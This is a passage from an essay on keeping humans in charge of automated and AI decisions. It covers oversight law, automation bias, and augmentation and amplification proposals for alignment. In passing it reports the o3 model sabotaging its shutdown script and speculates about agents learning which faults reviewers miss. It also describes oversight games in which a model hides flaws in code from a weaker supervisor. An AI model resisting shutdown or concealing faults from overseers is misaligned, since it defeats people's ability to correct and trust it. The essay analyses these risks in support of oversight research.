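The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The campaign group Public Law Project told Parliament that, for all other decisions, the bill removed the right to have a person meaningfully involved in making the decision.

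The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). This puts more of the burden on individuals, because a right of challenge helps only those who know about the decision and have time to object. The CJEU had stressed that the European prohibition, by contrast, applies whether or not anybody invokes it.

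The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Firms seem to struggle with this definition. ICO (2026) reported inconsistent practice in its assessment of the new guidance. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the ICO had also studied recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective oversight.

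California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output if that person cannot do so or finds the output misleading. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them.

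The corroboration can be weak because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a program wrongly recorded an employee as absent for three days, a manager who checks only the program's attendance log will confirm the mistake. The law also does not define "primarily," as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes. However, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

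The penalty is $500 per violation. If an hour's review costs $60, an employer that considers only the fine saves money on average by skipping it if the chance of a fine is below 12 per cent. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which should deter large employers more than the fine does.

Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting that it would require notices from firms using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). California also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Utah had let software renew prescriptions a few months earlier.

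| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similar effects | Take a real part, unless an exception applies | 2018 |
| UK rules of 2025 | Much the same | Reconsider the decision if someone asks | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of high-risk systems | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
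| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output before the employer acts on it | July 2027 |

### Weapons

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for weapons, because a person who has been killed cannot appeal. Requiring one can also do the most harm there, because an enemy can exploit the delay. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 29 seconds, so some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically while the crew supervises.

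The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. American policy therefore does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. An officer may exercise the required judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, without approving each target, just as a trader may switch on a trading program in the morning without approving each trade.

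The directive mainly regulates how the military develops and approves these weapons. It requires realistic testing and trained operators, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defences against missile attacks on ships and bases are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

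In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier could impose stricter limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that it was not seeking to use Claude for either, but that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully do. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings differed.

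Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough to control them. He did not argue that a machine should never decide to kill, and he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. His objection could disappear as models improve. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly on the ethical ground that software should not determine who dies, which would still apply if the models became reliable.

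Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but have not agreed on a treaty. The expert group working on a possible text must report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three, including Russia, voted against. But the convention's members work by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding rule that most countries want. Even if governments agreed on a treaty requiring "human control", they would have to decide whether activating a weapon counts as control.

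### Whether the required person can do the job

In 1960, Licklider noticed that some operators were left with whatever engineers could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why this made their jobs difficult. A designer automates a factory process because he considers people unreliable, then leaves them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But after about half an hour, people struggle to keep watching a screen for rare events. Their manual skills also decline without practice, and they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, when they need more skill than before.

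Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice cannot solve. If a computer makes better decisions than a person, using more information in less time, the person can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the fewest chances to learn from real faults. She added that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, which the next generation will lack. Catalini and colleagues predict the same shortage of skills with AI.

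Experiments on automation bias have since shown that people often rely on a usually reliable aid even when it fails. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that alerted them to events. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while those using only the instruments missed 3 per cent of those events. When the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

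Professionals do the same. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

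Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was.

This seems to conflict with the trial by Chanda and colleagues, in which dermatologists lost far more points by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. One likely reason is that the dermatologists gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion while they read the scan. The dermatologists' AI was also right much more often when they disagreed with it, so there was more good advice to ignore. A reviewer can make either mistake, and a law that only warns her about automation bias could make her ignore the machine more often when it is right.

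In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms with this evidence. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and others required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". He found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies called for. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they let an agency justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that an official will catch its mistakes, and then blame the official for missing them. Prosecutors in Arizona had similarly charged Uber's safety driver but not the company.

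Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show, under Green's proposal, why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though it would be slow. A strict version could also block an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, unless the agency has to test those officials as well.

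### Oversight that wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own task while approving the agent's actions, judging whether they are safe and following a long plan. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she starts to approve by habit. She also gets less practice at the work itself and becomes worse at judging it.

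They also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it in a deployed product. Developers often train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next users less careful. An agent might even learn which faults people rarely notice. This loop is plausible wherever a developer treats approval as a sign of quality.

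The evidence for lasting damage is also weaker than the slogan implies. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill. The auto mode trial at Anthropic supports the claim about fatigue but suggests that rest alone would not make people good reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, for example:

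| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the reviewer checks it as a whole |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
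| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work |

Under the first remedy, a doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's is less likely to adopt the machine's error but may become more attached to her own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who formed their own view first did slightly worse than those who saw the AI's view first, so the result doesn't support requiring reviewers to always commit first.

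Planted errors seem more useful because, unlike an approval rate, they show whether oversight works. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planting errors also makes them more common, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. But an employer could use the results to punish staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring proposals amount to workplace surveillance.

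They reply to three objections. They answer the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say people must still be alert enough to read them. They also doubt that alignment will make oversight unnecessary, because no system that serves people with conflicting needs can be free of failures.

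The last reply doesn't consider that another machine could do the checking. Software like auto mode could handle the routine checks so people can focus on choosing the plan. Mitchell and colleagues allow for some of this, since their list includes automated checks of anything that needs no judgment.

Most of the remedies take time, and users tend to dislike systems that force them to think, so a firm that competes on speed will adopt few of them voluntarily. Current and forthcoming laws do little to change this. Article 14 requires that overseers can be aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

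### A person to answer and to hear appeals

Having a person decide can be worthwhile even if the person is no more accurate than software. Someone who loses a job can ask a manager for reasons, tell her something that isn't in the file and persuade her to change her mind. If the manager acted dishonestly, a court can punish her. Human review may also be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, as a column in The Business Times argued about banks.

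A person can give an honest account of a decision only if she understands it. A clerk who just signs what a computer recommends can say only that the score was low, and if she also can't change the result, she is there to take the blame.

Appeals make better use of human time than routine approval. Suppose that software refuses 10,000 applications and is wrong about 200 of them. A person who spends six minutes on each refusal needs 1,000 hours, and only one file in 50 contains an error, the kind of rare event that Bainbridge expected people to miss. If half of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 2 per cent of the rest, there are 296 appeals, of which about a third are justified. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each needs 148 hours, and the applicants bring information that the software never had.

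This is the best defence of the British approach. The approach works only if people learn enough about a decision to challenge it, and SCHUFA's refusal to reveal its weights shows why they may not. The 100 wronged applicants who never appeal get no help, and they are probably the ones with the least time, money or confidence. No one will appeal against a loan the software should have refused, either. An appeal also comes too late when the damage is permanent, so requiring human approval in advance is easier to justify for surgery or an air strike than for a credit limit.

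### Taxes and research money

All these laws leave firms with a financial incentive to keep the human role as small as possible, and some economists would rather change that incentive. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that researchers, firms and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. Workers whom a machine makes more productive are still needed and can insist on a share of the gains, while those it can replace lose their bargaining power and with it their influence over how the gains are shared.

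Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitating humans is too modest a goal for AI. Most progress since ancient Greece came from doing things nobody could do before, so if the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job that existed then, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines.

US taxes encourage firms to replace workers with machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax rate was 25.5 to 33.5 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on software and equipment after the 2017 tax reform. If tax adds 25 per cent to the cost of a worker and 5 per cent to the cost of a machine, a job that costs $100 with a worker and $110 with a machine before tax costs $125 and $115.50 after tax. The firm therefore chooses the machine, even though it uses more resources.

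In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed making taxes on employing workers and on owning equipment and algorithms more equal. They also called for public funding of research into technology that complements workers, and for government experts to advise on whether tools sold for schools and health care actually complement workers. Public buyers can have a large effect in both fields because they pay for so much of the work.

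Equal taxes would change a firm's choice only where a worker and a machine cost about the same. If a machine does the job for $10, the firm will choose it under any realistic tax. The tax argument is therefore strongest for what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without being much better or cheaper, and weakest for very capable AI. Raising wages is also a different goal from keeping people in charge of decisions. A headset that tells a warehouse worker which shelf to visit may make her more productive and better paid while leaving her nothing to decide.

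Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and wants to automate all work, denies that policy can determine whether AI assists people or replaces them. Its founders argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that societies discover technologies more than they choose them. They point out that inventors have often had the same idea independently at about the same time, and that civilisations without contact developed similar tools. They think AI that only assists people may come first, but that AI that replaces them entirely will be more valuable, so somebody will build it. A country that abstains, they argue, only lets others go first.

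The founders would profit if customers and investors believed this, but their economic argument is the same as Gwern's and deserves an answer. Their historical examples mostly concern invention. They show that someone will probably discover how to automate a job, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular society will allow it. France and Germany had the same knowledge of nuclear power, but France gets about two thirds of its electricity from it, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

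Mechanize can reply that Germany could do without reactors because it had other sources of power, but that no country could do without full automation. That depends on how much requiring a human decision slows the work. As in the drafting example, a legally required review holds a job back more as AI speeds up the rest of it. A government that wants to keep such a law will then face much more pressure from firms whose foreign rivals have no such rule.

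## Proposals to augment humans as a route to alignment

Laws that require humans to stay in the loop become harder to follow as machines get faster, so some people would rather augment human intelligence. They hope that augmented humans could keep up with AI, and that AI would then serve human goals.

### Whether a person's goals survive

The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. A person has goals, and the machine has none of its own.
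2. The machine adds ability, as the clerk does for Engelbart's architect.
3. The person and the machine together therefore pursue the person's goals, only more effectively.
4. Those goals are human, so the combined system is aligned.

Augmenting humans is attractive because people can have human values without anyone writing them down. Programmers don't know how to state those values precisely enough for a powerful machine to pursue them safely.

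Quiter took some hope from the brain, where the newer neocortex does much of the planning that satisfies drives such as hunger, fear and attachment, which depend heavily on evolutionarily older parts. His case for extending humans depended on developers recreating that relationship. But people go on hunger strikes and use contraception, so the neocortex does not always serve the older drives.

A machine may have goals of its own, as the o3 model's sabotage of its shutdown script suggests. Even if it has none, the person using it may end up doing too little to steer it. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant to raise profits and checks the accounts once a month. She hasn't specified whether to cut wages, change suppliers or mislead customers, so the assistant's training determines which it does. She can overrule any of these choices once she learns of it, but she may know only what the assistant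 reports.

Advice can also change what she wants. If the assistant picks which customers' letters she reads, after a year her idea of what customers care about will largely reflect the letters it picked. The assistant can then follow her wishes exactly, even though it produced many of them. Friends, teachers and advertisers also shape people's wishes, but none of them advised one person on everything while measuring which advice worked. A company can train software on the later effects of the software's suggestions, as YouTube has done with its recommendation system.

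The last step confuses one person's goals with everybody's, since a loyal assistant would also make a swindler more capable. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a blog post in favour of merging people with AI, acknowledges a version of this problem. Even if people keep full control of their machines, they will probably still want to augment themselves, and so will have to compete with one another. In the long run, it argues, ordinary humans would fare little better competing against augmented descendants than against AI.

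### Musk's case for merging

Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, has made the best-known case for merging with AI. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that people could end up like gorillas, which survive in small parts of a world dominated by a more intelligent primate. He described Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI that would lead to a "democratization of intelligence".

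Musk argues that faster human communication would help with alignment. In a 2024 interview quoted by the unofficial site Muskwiki, he imagined an AI that communicates at terabits a second with a person who manages only bits a second. For the AI, "it's like talking to a tree". An AI can hardly know what a tree wants, so Musk concluded, in words Muskwiki also quotes, that a much higher human output rate would "better align collective human will with AI".

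A faster channel would help an AI that already wants to serve people, since, as Musk points out, a machine can't serve wishes it never learns about. But it would give an indifferent AI no reason to serve them. A forester knows a good deal about what trees need without any communication from them, and still decides for his own reasons whether to water them or cut them down. No plausible implant would close the speed gap Musk describes, either. One terabit a second is 100 billion times as fast as 10 bits a second, so a person who communicated a thousand times faster would still be 100 million times slower than the AI.

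The blog post argues on more technical grounds that a fairly simple translation between brains and neural networks should work, because both place representations of similar things close together. People could then add a language or a skill to their minds as developers add a module to a model. The post, which is speculative by its own description, identifies the speed of reading from and writing to the brain as the only fundamental obstacle and predicts working technology within a few decades.

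Quiter estimated that a useful interface would take six to 20 years if the number of electrodes doubled every year. The six-year estimate also assumed a roughly 300-fold improvement from other advances. He wanted as many people as possible to have implants, so that AI would serve people collectively rather than one individual. This partly answers the worry about the swindler, though the first buyers would still have a head start.

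Musk's forecast leaves little time to augment humans. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and people to have lost control in ten. He therefore doubts either that implants will arrive before then or that they will keep people in charge.

### Ten bits a second

The brain, rather than the fingers, may limit how fast humans produce output. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each letter of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. A fast typist copying a text makes ten keystrokes a second, and so produces about 10 bits. Meister told The Transmitter that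 the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them (2^10 = 1,024).

Tasks that need little movement give similar figures. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in nearly 12 bits a second. Solving it took him about as long. If his mind were much faster than his hands, solving the cube should have taken far longer than studying it.

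At 10 bits a second, an eight-hour day carries 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. A typical American home connection, which Zimmer (2024) puts at 262 million bits a second, could download that in about a thousandth of a second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey have different rates:

| Activity | Bits a second | Eight hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a response in a laboratory test | about 5 | 18 kB |
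| Typing English | 10 | 36 kB |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 | 64 kB |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 | 140 kB |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | 108–180 kB |

The result also depends on the method. Zheng and Meister get only 13 bits a second for listening to English, because they assume that the listener uses the whole context to predict what comes next. The figure of 39 comes from a study that used only the previous syllable to predict each one, so more of the speech counted as new information. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, call the figure of 10 contested and regard such estimates as accurate only to about a factor of ten.

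These rates count only differences that matter to the task, so they leave out the typist's yawns, the force of each keystroke, and most of what the brain does to keep the body upright. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). The conscious rate is the relevant one for alignment, because the argument depends on people telling the machine what they want.

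Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics accepts that people decide slowly, although he has a commercial interest in a higher estimate of the speed of thought. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he objects to the sharp line that Zheng and Meister draw between a fast "outer" brain that handles the senses and muscles and a slow "inner" brain that decides. He describes a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The choice carries one bit, but the player also sees the picture, feels the ball and corrects his aim. An implant that restored only the choice would leave out most of what makes the game worth playing. This is a good argument for better implants for people who are blind or paralysed, but not a reason to think anyone could instruct an AI faster.

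Bits also don't measure importance. Agreeing to an operation can carry one bit, and so can choosing tea over coffee. A typist who kept up the rate in the table for eight hours would produce 57,600 words, while the United States Constitution has fewer than 8,000. Ten bits a second is therefore plenty for stating goals, but far too little for supervising a large number of agents. If one person divided an eight-hour day among the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working at once in August 2026, each agent would get slightly under a second a day, enough for about ten yes-or-no answers.

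### What an implant would read

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. The implants they cite were slower. One decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute (1.5 bits a second), and another intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the same method. Both could transform the life of someone who can't speak or move, but would slow a healthy typist down.

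Better implants will read far more from the brain, but people may not be able to express much more. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes how much a device can record, how much a computer can decode from the recording, and how much of the decoded output the person confirms as something they want to say. Adding electrodes directly increases how much is recorded. It can also increase how much the person confirms, by reducing errors and saving effort, but the person eventually becomes the limiting factor. Jiang notes that all existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so nobody knows whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that an implant could reach. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit on conscious thought.

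An implant could avoid the bottleneck by acting without confirmation. But the brain prepares movements it then cancels and activates words the person never says. A person may feel a flash of anger at a colleague and have no wish to act on it. A machine that reads these signals has to decide which ones reflect what the person wants, and making that decision well is again the alignment problem.

Predicting the person's answer has a similar drawback. If an AI drafts a whole letter and the user approves it with a mental "yes", the letter goes out much faster than anyone could type it. But the AI has chosen all the words, and the user has made only one decision. The implant's bandwidth contributes little to the speed, since the user could approve the letter just as well with a mouse click.

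A more speculative idea is to move the part of the mind that makes decisions onto faster hardware. Nobody knows how to do this, and Angle argues that consciousness probably arises from the whole distributed system, in which case there may be no single part to move. Skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang points out that a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors, though he leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory.

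### People clever enough to solve the problem

Some researchers want to make people more intelligent. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that this could keep pace with AI. He compared upgrading a human brain to gradually enlarging a living bird until it was as big and fast as a Boeing 747, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. He thought building the aircraft from scratch might be easier.

Yudkowsky still thinks AI is on course to arrive before augmented humans, so he wants governments to stop it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to developing more capable AI, and suggest that humanity could use the time to create much more intelligent people. Those people would need to judge their own ideas well enough to recognise when an alignment plan only seems to work.

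Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute Yudkowsky founded, compares ways to increase human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). They include implants that connect brains to one another and gene editing in adults, but he is most hopeful about choosing or changing the genes of future children.

The simplest genetic method is to create several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with perfect genetic prediction, choosing it would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos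 for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that the predictions then available would gain only about 2.5 points.

Even small average gains make very high scores noticeably more common. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the spread stayed the same, an average gain of 2.5 points would raise that to about one in 430, and a gain of 11.5 points to about one in 80. But the world already has millions of people at that level, and they have not solved alignment. Benson-Tilsen seeks much larger gains, which would need methods that nobody has yet safely used to produce a child.

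The children also have to grow up, and one conceived in early 2027 would not turn 25 until 2052. Meanwhile, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. On Musk's forecast, people would lose control when the child was about nine. Editing genes in adults would avoid the wait, but no one has shown that it can make them more intelligent.

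Benson-Tilsen has argued that AI researchers still lack some of the ideas they need for the most dangerous kind of AI, and that finding them could take decades. He also thinks that if everybody funds only projects that would help within ten years, nobody will be ready for AI that takes 30. Even someone who expects AI soon therefore has a sound reason to fund some slow work. But if AI comes soon, enhancement can help only after something else has stopped it, which is why Yudkowsky wants the halt first.

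Unlike Musk's merger, this plan does not need an augmented person to stay in charge of every powerful machine. The new researchers would have to work out how to make AI safe, and their results would go into machines. Selfishness is also less of a threat to this plan, because only some of the enhanced people would need to care about alignment. However, some of them could also build dangerous AI sooner, a risk that Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. Their parents could hope they would choose to work on alignment but could not decide for them.

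### Iterated amplification

AI assistants can augment a person without surgery or a 25-year wait. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to use them to train a very capable system without losing the person's judgment. He set it out with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The procedure, iterated amplification, runs as follows:

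1. Train a weak assistant to do small jobs as a particular person would.
2. Give the person a harder question and many copies of the assistant. The person splits the question into parts, hands them to the copies and combines their answers.
3. Train a new assistant to give immediately the answer that the person and the copies reached slowly.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new assistant.

In symbols, if *H* is the person and *A*ₙ the assistant after *n* rounds:

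*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ))

"Amplify" is the slow teamwork in step 2 and "distil" is the training in step 3. For example, a doctor checking whether a new drug is safe for a patient might ask one copy which medicines the patient takes, another how each affects the liver, and a third how the new drug affects it. If she consults ten copies, and each copy's answer distils ten answers from the previous round, an assistant after six rounds would in principle condense a million small pieces of work. AlphaGo's successor learned in a similar way. It searched many lines of play to find a better move than its first guess, then trained itself to guess that move immediately.

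The 2018 experiments used only five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in the person's place. The system learned to solve them nearly as well as one trained directly on the correct answers. This showed that the loop can work when a problem splits neatly into parts, but not that people can split up a question such as whether a model is safe to release.

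Iterated amplification keeps a human in the loop only during training. Afterwards the trained assistant works alone, so the method is a way to build an aligned autonomous system.

### Small errors over many rounds

Each round copies the last, so mistakes can accumulate. Suppose each round's assistant preserves 99 per cent of what the previous one kept of the person's intent. After 50 rounds, about 61 per cent (0.99^50) would remain.

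One of Christiano's two replies, in *Reliability amplification*, is to combine several copies of a model so that a rare failure in one doesn't decide the result. If each of three copies errs independently in 1 per cent of cases, a majority errs in only about 0.03 per cent. The chance of getting through 50 rounds without a majority error would then be about 98.5 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

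Christiano's more important reply, in *Corrigibility* (2017), is that errors need not accumulate if the assistant helps people find and correct them. A roughly corrigible assistant, one that tries to keep people informed and able to change it, would help make its successor more corrigible. He describes a "broad basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough to the right behaviour moves closer to it.

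His reply changes the calculation. Let *d* be the gap between the assistant's behaviour and the person's intent. If each round adds an error *e* and corrects a share *c* of the existing gap, then:

*d*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *c*) × *d*ₙ + *e*

The gap settles at *e*/*c*, where *e* is the new error added each round and *c* is the share of the gap that people correct. If each round adds 1 per cent of new error and people correct a fifth of the gap, it never exceeds 5 per cent. If they find and correct only a fiftieth, it heads towards 50 per cent. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether *c* stays high once the assistant is better than the person at the work.

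In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce a system that copies what a person does and picks up nothing else. If the system also picked up something unwanted that never showed in its ordinary answers, nobody would have a reason to correct it, and copies of the system working together might make it worse.

### Weak judges and strong models

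Researchers have begun to measure how well a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different abilities play four games against each other. In one game, a model hid a flaw in code and a second model tried to find it. In another, two models debated a question in front of a judge.

They then used the results to calculate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a somewhat stronger one, which then supervised the next, much as assistants do in iterated amplification. If the final model were rated 400 points above the first, supervision would succeed in 51.7 per cent of cases in the debate game but only 10 per cent in the code game, and less often for wider gaps. In chess, a 400-point gap gives the weaker player about one point in 11. The projections come from games in which one model always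 tries to win, so they describe supervision of a hostile system and may underestimate the chance of success with one that is trying to help.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10 per cent more accurately when two AI systems argued in front of them than when one advised them. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, but it also moved sceptics towards the right answers. The experimenters could score the judges only because they chose claims with known answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman AI researcher could not do.

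In the dermatology trial, the doctors were weaker judges than the AI assistant. They corrected about a third of its errors but also ended up wrong in about a tenth of the cases it had right. A correction rate of a third would be excellent in Christiano's loop, but the doctors also added ten times as much new error as the example allows. In Anthropic's auto mode trial, the testers caught only 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed.

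These experiments suggest that people's ability to correct a stronger system depends heavily on the task and on how the system presents its work. They don't yet show that people can keep correcting a system as it improves over many rounds, because nobody has run Christiano's full loop with people on questions whose answers they couldn't check.

### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed helping alignment researchers think faster, with a person involved throughout, instead of building agents to do the research for them. The researchers would work with a base model, a language model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Kees and janus regarded such a model as a simulator, which can imitate many characters and arguments without having a lasting aim of its own.

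The researcher works with the model through a program such as Loom, which shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. She might write a paragraph about a problem, read five possible continuations, drop four and extend the fifth, then later return to a branch she dropped. The model supplies variety and broad knowledge, while the researcher sets the long-term direction and so keeps what Engelbart called the executive capability. Part of setting the direction is deciding when a line of thought has reached a dead end, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at.

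This avoids much of what can go wrong in iterated amplification, because no assistant trains its successor and a person chooses every branch. But it is slower, since the model pauses while she reads. Kees and janus also admitted that the approach might not help alignment much, and that the same tools could speed up research on more dangerous AI. Someone who reads a base model's arguments all day can also absorb their assumptions, even if the model has no aims of its own.

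AI companies have since relied more on the agents that Kees and janus wanted to avoid. A researcher who reads every branch can't do as much work as such agents now do at OpenAI, so she would have to show that her work is better by enough to make up for the smaller amount.

### What has to go into the machine

Quiter concluded that developers should build alignment into the machine in advance rather than rely on augmentation to provide it. All of these proposals need some version of that. An implant has to distinguish wishes from other thoughts, enhanced researchers would have to work out how to align an AI, and iterated amplification is a method of training one. Even a simulator has to describe the world without bias that its user can't detect.

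The best reply is that building human values into AI may be more dangerous than leaving them out. If developers give a powerful agent a slightly wrong version of what people want, it will pursue the error with all its ability and may resist correction. A system with no goals avoids this risk. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* argues that people need "a monopoly on agency", much as a state needs a monopoly on force. It proposes that people leave goals out of their machines, augment themselves, and keep any agents they do build under close control. The post cited models such as GPT-4 as evidence that capable systems without agency are easy to build and not dangerous in themselves.

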